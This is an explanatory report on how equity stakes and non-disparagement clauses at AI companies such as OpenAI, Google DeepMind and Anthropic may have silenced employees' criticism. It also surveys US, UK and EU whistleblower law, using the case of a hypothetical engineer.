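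A donor who weighs every life equally would have very little reason to risk human extinction for more money to donate. If an extra $1 million for charity saved 200 lives, it would justify at most a 1 in 40 million increase in the risk of killing all eight billion people. Even a slim chance of preventing such a catastrophe would justify giving up a lot of donations. But if the donor decides that a warning would achieve nothing, speaking out seems only to take money from people who need it, and the donor can persuade themselves to stay silent as easily as a selfish person could.

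### When talk of danger raises the share price

A warning might also make shareholders richer instead of costing them money. Saying that a company's AI could threaten humanity implies that the AI is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers pay for powerful AI. If that impression raises the share price by more than the fear of delay, regulation or lawsuits lowers it, staff with equity have a reason to exaggerate the risk. For this reason, some sceptics dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing.

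Amodei's essay says that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it had been arguing for AI regulation and export controls, which fits the theory. People had told him the company should stop because its advocacy could bring unfavourable treatment. The rise shows that a company can call for regulation and still grow very quickly, but not that the warnings caused the growth, since Anthropic's sales were also rising fast.

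Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing. If such warnings helped sell shares, a document written for potential buyers would be a natural place for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and judged that it played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The evidence is limited because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously and this one was aimed at investors. A company could still find dramatic warnings useful when it talks to customers, recruits or politicians.

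The effect of a stake probably depends on what the warning is about. Saying that AI could kill everyone within ten years makes the whole industry sound important and blames no particular product, while saying that the company's new model failed a safety test and should be delayed for six months threatens this year's sales. A slowdown that binds every company is also easier for a shareholder to accept than one that binds only their own, because rivals cannot use the time to overtake. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not take most of the steps in "Pacing the Frontier" unless the rest of the industry did too.

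Employees may also have reasons other than money to exaggerate the danger. Those who work on safety may get larger teams and more influence when their colleagues take it seriously, whatever happens to the share price.

An employee with equity could have a reason to give a high estimate of catastrophic risk in a survey about AI in general, but a low one when a colleague asks about the model the company plans to release next month. A survey with only the general question would not detect any tendency to understate the risk from the company's own products.

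## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and what happened when they became public?

In the spring of 2024, safety researchers were leaving OpenAI and saying very little about why they left. William Saunders had worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep very capable AI under human control. He resigned in February and answered "no comment" when people asked why, as *OpenAI Exodus* records. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, announced his departure in May with the words "I resigned". A few days later he explained that he was worried OpenAI had moved away from a safety-focused culture.

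On 17 May, the day Leike gave that explanation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a reason for the general quiet. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later Vox published a second article by Piper, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones.

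### The terms, from the first grant to the last day

The pressure on departing employees came from terms they had accepted much earlier, when OpenAI gave them equity. Staff held their units through separate companies named Aestas. An OpenAI exit letter refers to the governing agreements of two such companies and the grant agreement each employee had made with one of them. Under section 4 of the grant agreement, employees could keep their vested units only if they signed "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" of leaving.

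Vox found that the founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI further powers. OpenAI could reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and could decide who took part in tender offers. Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value". OpenAI's official figure for that value was $0.

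OpenAI's power over dismissed staff made speaking up riskier for current employees, who could lose their vested equity as well as their unvested equity if they were dismissed. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him after he sent its board a memo about weak cybersecurity. According to the summary of his account in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information. OpenAI had not responded to his account more than a week after he gave it.

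An employee who noticed the 60-day rule on joining could reasonably have expected to sign a release of claims on leaving, which is usually a promise not to sue. The document OpenAI gave leavers went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from 2024, quotes its main clauses. Leavers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Because the clause covers disparaging statements as well as defamatory ones, it appears to include true criticism. Leavers also promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". If they broke these promises, they would owe OpenAI compensation for all the damage it suffered, with no upper limit.

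People who had read the agreement disagreed about how much it prohibited. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated another clause, on interference with OpenAI's relationships, as a ban on almost anything that might harm the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was only meant to stop departing employees from taking OpenAI's business relationships. The post's writers weren't sure he was wrong. Another former employee, who had signed, assumed that the non-disparagement clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI would sue over a true statement. A former employee would have had to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would enforce the clause.

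OpenAI offered departing employees very little in return for signing. One agreement Vox found named the employee's own vested equity as the payment. Companies that want a departing employee's silence typically offer severance, so an employee who refuses gives up money they never had. By refusing, an OpenAI employee with $5 million in vested units stood to lose $5 million they already thought of as theirs. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

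### Seven days to sign

The grant agreement allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. That left very little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a long contract with millions of dollars at stake. One departing employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

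A lawyer who drafts such agreements contacted Mowshowitz to argue that most of this was standard practice. The lawyer thought that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that people who sign without legal advice have only themselves to blame. But even this lawyer found the seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable, and thought a release of claims should not have turned into a lifelong, secret ban on criticism. Three weeks would have been more normal. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI does seem to have extended the deadline whenever a leaver pushed back, but most leavers gave in.

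### From cancelling equity to freezing it

One former employee declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity and threatened instead to block him from selling it. OpenAI warned in the later documents that unless he signed, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales that OpenAI arranged while it was a private company.

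A leaver with $5 million in units would have lost them all under the first threat, and under the second would have kept them but might have had no way to sell them. Someone whom OpenAI had shut out of sales from May 2024 onwards would have missed those of December 2024, October 2025 and August 2026, and would still be waiting for a stock market listing. Their units might have gained value during the wait, since OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between the first of those sales and the last. But nobody could have promised them that in 2024, and they could not have used the money to buy a house, for example, until they were able to sell.

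The two threats may have felt nearly the same to some safety researchers, because people who think AI could transform or destroy society within a few years have little use for money they would receive in ten years.

The second threat also meant OpenAI could keep its leverage and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Mowshowitz called control over tender offers the company's "ace in the hole" and advised former employees to sell everything at the next opportunity.

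### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Piper's first article named one person who had refused to sign, Daniel Kokotajlo. He had left OpenAI by 18 April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). He expected to lose all his equity by refusing to sign.

Kokotajlo described the cost in a forum thread that the user simeon_c had started to ask whether donors should compensate him. He found the equity hard to value, but thought it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. He also told people not to worry, because the family was doing fine.

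Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a little. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so in exchange for most of his family's wealth he kept only the freedom to state opinions and to criticise the company using public information.

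Some people in the thread wondered whether Kokotajlo's refusal was worth it, since if he would have given the money away, the donations might have done more good than his freedom to speak. One participant thought it clearly was, because a person who has signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should not hold a senior role in AI safety or policy, and Kokotajlo might well take such a role. Another objected to treating all agreements alike. He had signed at least three NDAs with OpenAI, one just to attend an event, and thought only secret promises not to criticise should disqualify anyone.

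A third participant assumed that Kokotajlo was talking about unvested equity, but later corrected the comment, adding that OpenAI's terms had turned out to be "unusually brutal". Even well-informed outsiders did not expect a company to threaten vested equity.

Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed is probably too strong. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either had not signed the agreement or had never received it. At least one person who avoided it had left before the vesting cliff, and so had no vested equity for OpenAI to threaten. But Kokotajlo is the only person on the list the post describes as refusing the agreement.

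### Did Altman know?

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology the next day, 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the company had never clawed any back. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he was embarrassed by it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

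Nothing in the leaked documents contradicts Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But the claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company has little need to carry out a threat when almost everyone complies. Kokotajlo's case had not yet tested the claim either, because if he left around 18 April, he still had about a month of his 60 days left when Altman apologised.

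His claim of ignorance is harder to accept. Vox obtained several documents that OpenAI's leaders had signed:

| Document | Who signed it |
|---|---|
| Exit letter requiring a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| The release itself, with the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
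| Founding papers of the company that held staff equity, dated 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman |

All three signatures on the page of the founding papers that Piper checked were Altman's. Those papers contained the 60-day rule, the power to wipe out dismissed staff's equity and control over tender offers. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem, but he did not answer the question.

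Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he read every clause. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared for them. Mowshowitz thought this excuse implausible, because lawyers do not normally add such an unusual term without consulting the client. His post also includes the argument that Altman cannot have believed that departing employees were all signing lifelong promises of silence for nothing. This argument only works if Altman knew they were signing such promises. It is also weakened by evidence that OpenAI could get at least some people to sign without threatening their equity. A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and gave no equity, had also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

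Kwon is in a more difficult position than Altman because the exit letter with Kwon's signature stated the condition in one plain sentence. In a leaked message to staff, he acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019, said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for the delay.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the problem, and therefore on how fast it acted. Kwon's "month" suggests the second half of April, while Mowshowitz reports that the company claimed to have noticed in February. Documents given to leavers as late as 29 April still contained the old terms. If Kwon's date is right, OpenAI was perhaps a week or two slow to change its forms, but if February is right, it kept pressing people to sign for about two months after it knew there was a problem.

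### Releasing former staff

After the second article, OpenAI went further and told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI told former employees in a memo, which Mowshowitz quotes from the broadcaster CNBC, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose.

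The release left several doubts. In some of the emails, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. One former employee pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, which made the legal status of an email from OpenAI alone unclear. Mowshowitz raised a similar objection. Hilton was more willing to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt but still expected the episode to keep discouraging criticism.

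The secrecy clause could also make it difficult for people to say they had been released. The former employee from 2017 received an email that released them only from the bans on criticism and on soliciting (recruiting OpenAI's staff or approaching its clients). They wanted to say so publicly, then realised they had also promised never to reveal that the agreement existed. They asked OpenAI for permission to mention it, and the company agreed. People who joined later seem to have received more broadly worded releases, so this may not have held many others back. But anyone equally careful and less willing to write to their old employer would not have said publicly that they were free to criticise the company.

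*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to find out who was still under the clause. The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements in which a company declares that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the company receives one, it deletes the statement, and readers can infer why. The post invited former OpenAI staff who were free of the clause to say so publicly. If two former colleagues do so and a third does not, people have some reason to wonder whether the third is still bound. The signal is weak, because the third may not have seen the post or may dislike publicity.

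The post's main concern was former OpenAI staff who had moved into government and independent testing, where they might have to judge OpenAI's models. Three of the people it first listed turned out never to have signed the agreement. One commenter doubted that the non-disparagement clause made much difference in such jobs, because officials already have good reason not to criticise individual companies in public and several of these roles require people to give up their equity. The commenter later conceded that the agreement did more damage when the person who signed it was more prominent and credible.

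### Who could still sell

OpenAI's promises about cancelled equity did not remove the second threat, that former employees could be excluded from share sales. When Vox asked about it, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply did not cover how much a former employee could sell, or whether one who had refused to sign could sell at all. Piper wrote that OpenAI should promise not to exclude anyone for criticising it or for declining to sign a document.

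Former employees could take part in the sale to SoftBank that December on better terms than before, but their guaranteed limit was still lower than that of current staff. A limit that applies to every former employee is much less useful for punishing a critic than a power to exclude individuals, but it does give staff another financial reason to stay.

In June 2024, a few weeks after Piper's articles, Kokotajlo, Hilton and their co-signers published the "right to warn" letter. They demanded that companies stop banning risk-related criticism and threatening vested benefits, two practices that correspond closely to the exit papers. The signers addressed AI companies in general, so a promise from OpenAI alone would not have satisfied them. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and so accepted the kind of duty that Kokotajlo was still under.

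### The exit papers in court

The exit agreements came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to consider a brief arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration about Altman. According to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

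Markov had financial interests on both sides. He worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Greed is therefore an unlikely motive for the declaration, though what he said could still be false. About a year after OpenAI promised to leave vested equity alone, a former employee with a lot of it was willing to accuse the company's chief executive of lying.

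The judge refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* quotes the order, in which the judge found that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court. The judge therefore did not rule on whether Markov was right.

The case went to trial in spring 2026. Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that she had left after it decided to dissolve her team, which worked on the risks of AGI. The jury also saw recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former director, who said of Altman that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. She was describing the period before his brief removal in November 2023, so her testimony bears on his general honesty and only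 indirectly on what he knew about the exit papers.

Musk's lawyers also asked an OpenAI witness, Joshua Achiam, about his own stake, and he confirmed that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Lawyers routinely ask such questions to suggest to a jury that a witness may be biased, but readers of a company's risk report rarely get to ask them.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI within two hours, because Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. Since the verdict was about the missed deadline, it did not settle what Altman knew when he signed the founding papers.

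### How many people did the threat silence?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. When the post appeared, only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The estimate is rough because it relies on an incomplete list of former staff and assumes that most of them signed. Many of the people the clause covered may have had no criticism to make.

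The threat can explain the silence of former employees better than that of current ones. Former employees could not mention the agreement, so many people who still worked at OpenAI did not know about it and could not have been deterred by it. Staff who kept quiet while employed must mostly have had other reasons.

One former employee who signed, and who went on to work at the testing organisation METR, wrote in reply to the post that, as far as they could recall, financial penalties had never affected their decisions. It had not occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity or block its sale, and they had sold all of it the year before to avoid a conflict of interest. The agreement probably did influence them, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their promises so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information.

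The same person said that they and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies outside a small circle. The main reasons they gave were confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics and their friends, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. All three could remain even if OpenAI withdrew every threat against vested equity. This is one person's recollection, and they had less to fear than most because they had already sold their equity.

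Mowshowitz suspected the effect was much larger. He argued that if former employees had been free to speak when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, they might have backed up the board's complaint that he had not been candid, and the dismissal might have lasted. This is possible, but it depends on what former staff knew and would have said, and on whether that would have swayed the employees and investors who wanted Altman back.

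What former employees did after OpenAI released them gives a little more evidence of whether the clause had kept them quiet. If it had been the main thing holding them back, many should have spoken out once OpenAI lifted it. Twelve signed the 2025 brief, including Saunders, who had answered "no comment" in early 2024. Kokotajlo and Krueger had never been under the agreement, and Campbell left after OpenAI had promised to drop the clause from its standard papers. So at most nine people, out of perhaps 500, could have promised not to criticize OpenAI and then done so openly in that filing. Others may have spoken elsewhere, and some may have stayed quiet because they did not trust the release or still hoped to sell their units.

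## Which other AI companies have restricted criticism, and can such clauses be enforced?

OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity was unusual. Promises not to criticise an employer, however, have been standard in separation agreements for years, as the attorney Christine Shen wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (2024). At least two other leading AI companies have used such promises. Google DeepMind put a lifetime ban on criticism in UK employment contracts, and Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

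### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned from DeepMind on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that her reason differed from that of researchers who had quit other companies because they feared AI might turn against humanity.

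Liguori had promised never to criticise Google in public, but she gave interviews anyway. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but felt that "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she said the risk was worth taking and encouraged others to take it too.

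Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. The Washington Post, which had seen one of the contracts and interviewed two employees, reported the dispute on 3 November. Many staff had to sign the clause to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens discussed it internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that if the clause could not be enforced, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people".

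Google made two concessions. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson also confirmed that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from contracts for new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google has not changed the older contracts, though staff want it to. The spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports.

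Neither concession lets current staff criticise Google in public. People who leave are better off, but they have only an executive's promise. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on that promise, though the company can often withdraw it by giving reasonable notice. A signed amendment would be safer. Former OpenAI staff had the same worry in 2024, when some of them received emails saying only that the company did not intend to enforce their agreements.

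Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. Staff who learned of it only after Liguori resigned must have had other reasons for keeping quiet before then. Now that they know about the clause, it could deter them despite Google's assurance.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In 2024, soon after the news about OpenAI, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in an online forum that his company had also used non-disparagement clauses, including them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

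McCandlish promised that anyone who had signed such a clause could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised concerns about safety at the company. He also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. Another forum user called that description false, and a former employee confirmed that their agreement had explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence or terms. McCandlish replied that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a secret agreement, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

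His promise covered only safety, so someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's treatment of staff or its political lobbying could not tell whether the company might enforce the clause. Anthropic released the former employee in the forum from the whole agreement, but did not say there whether it would do the same for others. It also said it would keep honouring its existing obligations, including those in mutual agreements.

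The clauses probably applied to only some of the people who left, because companies usually offer severance to staff they dismiss or lay off. One person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said they never received such an agreement. The founder of another start-up wrote in the same discussion that both severance templates he had been given, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Anthropic may simply have adopted its lawyers' usual wording, which would make the clauses less sinister, though they would still be just as binding on the people who signed.

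### Meta, xAI and other companies

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook (now Meta), signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. After she published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company, in 2025, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator (a private judge) that stopped her from promoting it. The link-sharing site Hacker News listed a Guardian article from that September under the title *Meta exposé author faces $50k fine per breach of non-disparagement agreement*. With a fixed sum like this, the company does not have to prove how much each remark cost it. Wynn-Williams did not work on AI, though, and there is no public evidence of what Meta asks its AI researchers to sign.

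Nothing is publicly known about xAI's exit papers either. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, could buy back vested shares for nothing from people it dismissed for cause, and could exclude staff from share sales for breaking company policies. Those rules date from before SpaceX acquired xAI and listed on the stock market, and it is unclear whether any of them apply to xAI's researchers.

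There is no public evidence on whether Microsoft, Mistral or the Chinese developers have restricted criticism. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because OpenAI's agreement forbade people to mention it and some DeepMind staff did not know what was in their own contracts.

### Why a threat to vested equity presses hardest

The clauses come in three designs, which differ in what the company offers or threatens to get a signature:

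| Design | Example | When the person must decide | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring clause | Google DeepMind | Before starting work | The job |
| Severance clause | Anthropic, until 2024 | On leaving | Severance pay, often a few weeks' or months' salary |
| Equity-backed clause | OpenAI, until 2024 | On leaving | Vested equity, possibly worth millions |

A clause signed at hiring covers the most people, because it applies to current staff and to those who leave before any of their equity vests. They sign it before they have seen anything worth criticising, so they may feel they are giving nothing up. But once they have left, the company has no payment to withhold, so it has to sue if it wants to punish a critic.

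A non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement gives people a real choice, since they can turn down the money and remain free to speak. It also doesn't bind many of the most likely critics, because companies usually don't offer severance to people who resign in protest.

An equity-backed clause applies to anyone who has vested equity, including people who resign on principle. The amount at stake is usually far larger than severance, and it grows with the share price. Suppose Priya, the engineer who left the fictional company Northlight and thinks its public safety policy is reckless, has signed a clause that her lawyer thinks has a 20 per cent chance of being upheld in court. Her expected loss from criticising Northlight would be $15,000 if she could lose $75,000 in severance, but $1 million if she could lose $5 million in vested equity.

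Equity also gives the company a practical advantage. To recover severance from Priya, Northlight would have to take her to court. But if it controls the records of who owns its equity, it can cancel her units or exclude her from the next share sale, and then she has to sue. She might have to pay lawyers for years while she can't access most of her wealth.

A stock market listing weakens this threat. Once Priya's shares are in her own brokerage account and she is free to sell them, Northlight cannot cancel them with an entry in its books. It would have to go to court to get them back, as it would with severance pay.

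### Is the promise a valid contract?

The First Amendment protects free speech from government restriction, but it does not generally stop a private company from enforcing a promise that someone made voluntarily. Whether Priya is bound depends first on ordinary contract law, and then on whether a statute overrides the contract.

In American and English law, a contract usually requires each side to give something. The company gives a job in exchange for a clause signed at hiring, and money it did not already owe in exchange for one signed as part of a severance deal. A clause backed by equity is more doubtful, because a company that hands over what an employee has already earned seems to be giving nothing new.

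OpenAI could answer this objection by arguing that the equity had always been conditional, since its grant agreements had said from the start that people would keep their vested units only if they signed a release on leaving. A commenter in the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, who had not seen the contracts, thought this argument would fail because agreeing to sign a "general release" did not mean agreeing to lifelong silence. In the commenter's view, OpenAI had therefore added a major new term when employees left and offered nothing in return.

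Courts could still disagree, depending partly on which state's law applied. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, give a lot of weight to what the parties agreed. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court let a partnership withhold deferred payments from former partners who had joined competitors, without asking whether the restriction was reasonable. It treated the payments as a benefit that was conditional on not competing. A company might defend a non-disparagement clause tied to equity in the same way, though a ban on criticism raises different public policy questions from a ban on competing.

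California law protects employees more because it forbids employers to take back earned wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court allowed a company to keep the unvested shares of an employee who had resigned, on the grounds that he had not yet earned them. That reasoning would not help a company that cancelled vested shares, but the law is unsettled on whether every kind of equity counts as wages.

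### What American law protects

Several American laws override these clauses, but mostly for reports to an official about a particular kind of wrongdoing.

**Rule 21F-17** of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and to all three designs. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let staff report to the regulator but made them give up any reward for doing so. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

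An AI researcher could use the rule if their company had misled investors about its safety tests. It would protect what they told the SEC, but not the same statement made to a newspaper. It also does not cover a danger, however serious, that the company has described honestly to investors.

**Federal labour law.** The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a hospital had offered eleven workers severance on condition that they did not disparage it or reveal the terms. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that offering such a broad agreement was illegal, even if nobody signed.

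The decision is federal law's most direct challenge to severance clauses, but it is fragile. An appeals court later upheld the result without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on applying it. The Act also excludes supervisors and managers, who may include many of the best-informed people at an AI company. Staff who object together to unsafe working conditions have a good claim to the Act's protection, but a lone researcher who warns that a model endangers the public has a weaker one because the warning is not clearly about working conditions.

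Under California's Silenced No More Act, an exit agreement cannot stop an employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, discrimination or other conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal. The act protects public statements as well as reports to officials. The same limit applies to non-disparagement clauses that an employer requires as a condition of employment.

But the Act doesn't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is what many AI researchers want to warn about. It also does little to prevent rushed deadlines. Employers must tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually meet that minimum.

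A California judge ruled in January 2022 that a Google confidentiality agreement was so broad that it worked as an illegal ban on taking another job, according to Fudzilla's *Google NDA break California labour laws* (2022). Google also settled a lawsuit that began after its subsidiary Nest fired a worker for complaining about managers on Facebook. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that Google had accused the worker of breaking its rules on confidential data. These disputes show how a company can use broad confidentiality rules to punish criticism even without a non-disparagement clause.

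**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that develop the most powerful AI models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The companies also may not retaliate against those employees for reporting one. The conduct they report need not be illegal. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

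The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may fall outside it. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to certain people inside the company, but not to the public. The text does not mention former employees. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 shortly before it passed.

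The **AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, a federal bill, would protect a wider group, including former employees and contractors across the country. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The bill would also stop companies from removing these rights by contract. It would cover reports to regulators, Congress and people within the company who can act on them, but not statements to the press.

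Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. If it is still not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What British and European law protects

UK law gives DeepMind's staff a better chance of protection when they speak publicly. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The conduct therefore does not have to be illegal. The protection continues after the worker leaves the company.

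Workers qualify for protection most easily by reporting to their employer or an official regulator. To go public, they generally must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and not be speaking for personal gain. They must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if they do. A tribunal then decides whether going public was reasonable in all the circumstances, which someone who signed a lifetime clause can find hard to predict.

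A dispute at DeepMind may show how far the law protects criticism made inside a company. An AI engineer used emails, internal forums and flyers to protest against Google's work for the Israeli government, and is now suing for unlawful dismissal, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). The engineer argues that emailing and leafleting colleagues was whistleblowing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google DeepMind disputes the account, and the two sides disagree on whether the engineer resigned.

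The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects current and former workers, contractors and shareholders who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and a contract cannot waive this protection. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The directive protects people who go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they have good reason to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would not deal with the problem properly. In both cases they need reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law, so the directive does not protect a researcher who thinks the company is obeying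 a law that is too weak.

### Could Priya call Northlight reckless?

Suppose Priya, having left Northlight, writes in a newspaper that its public safety policy is reckless. She reveals no secrets, and she does not accuse the company of breaking any law. The whistleblower laws would mostly fail to protect her:

| Law | Her article | What it could protect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rule 21F-17 | Not protected | Telling the SEC that Northlight misled investors about safety |
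| Federal labour law | Probably not protected | Joining colleagues to object to their working conditions |
| California's limits on clauses | Not protected | Saying publicly that Northlight broke the law at work |
| SB 53 | Not protected | Reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general while she was a safety employee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Not protected | Reporting a serious danger to a regulator or Congress |
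| UK law | Possibly protected | Reporting the danger to Northlight or a regulator first |
| EU law | Probably not protected | Reporting a breach of the AI Act |

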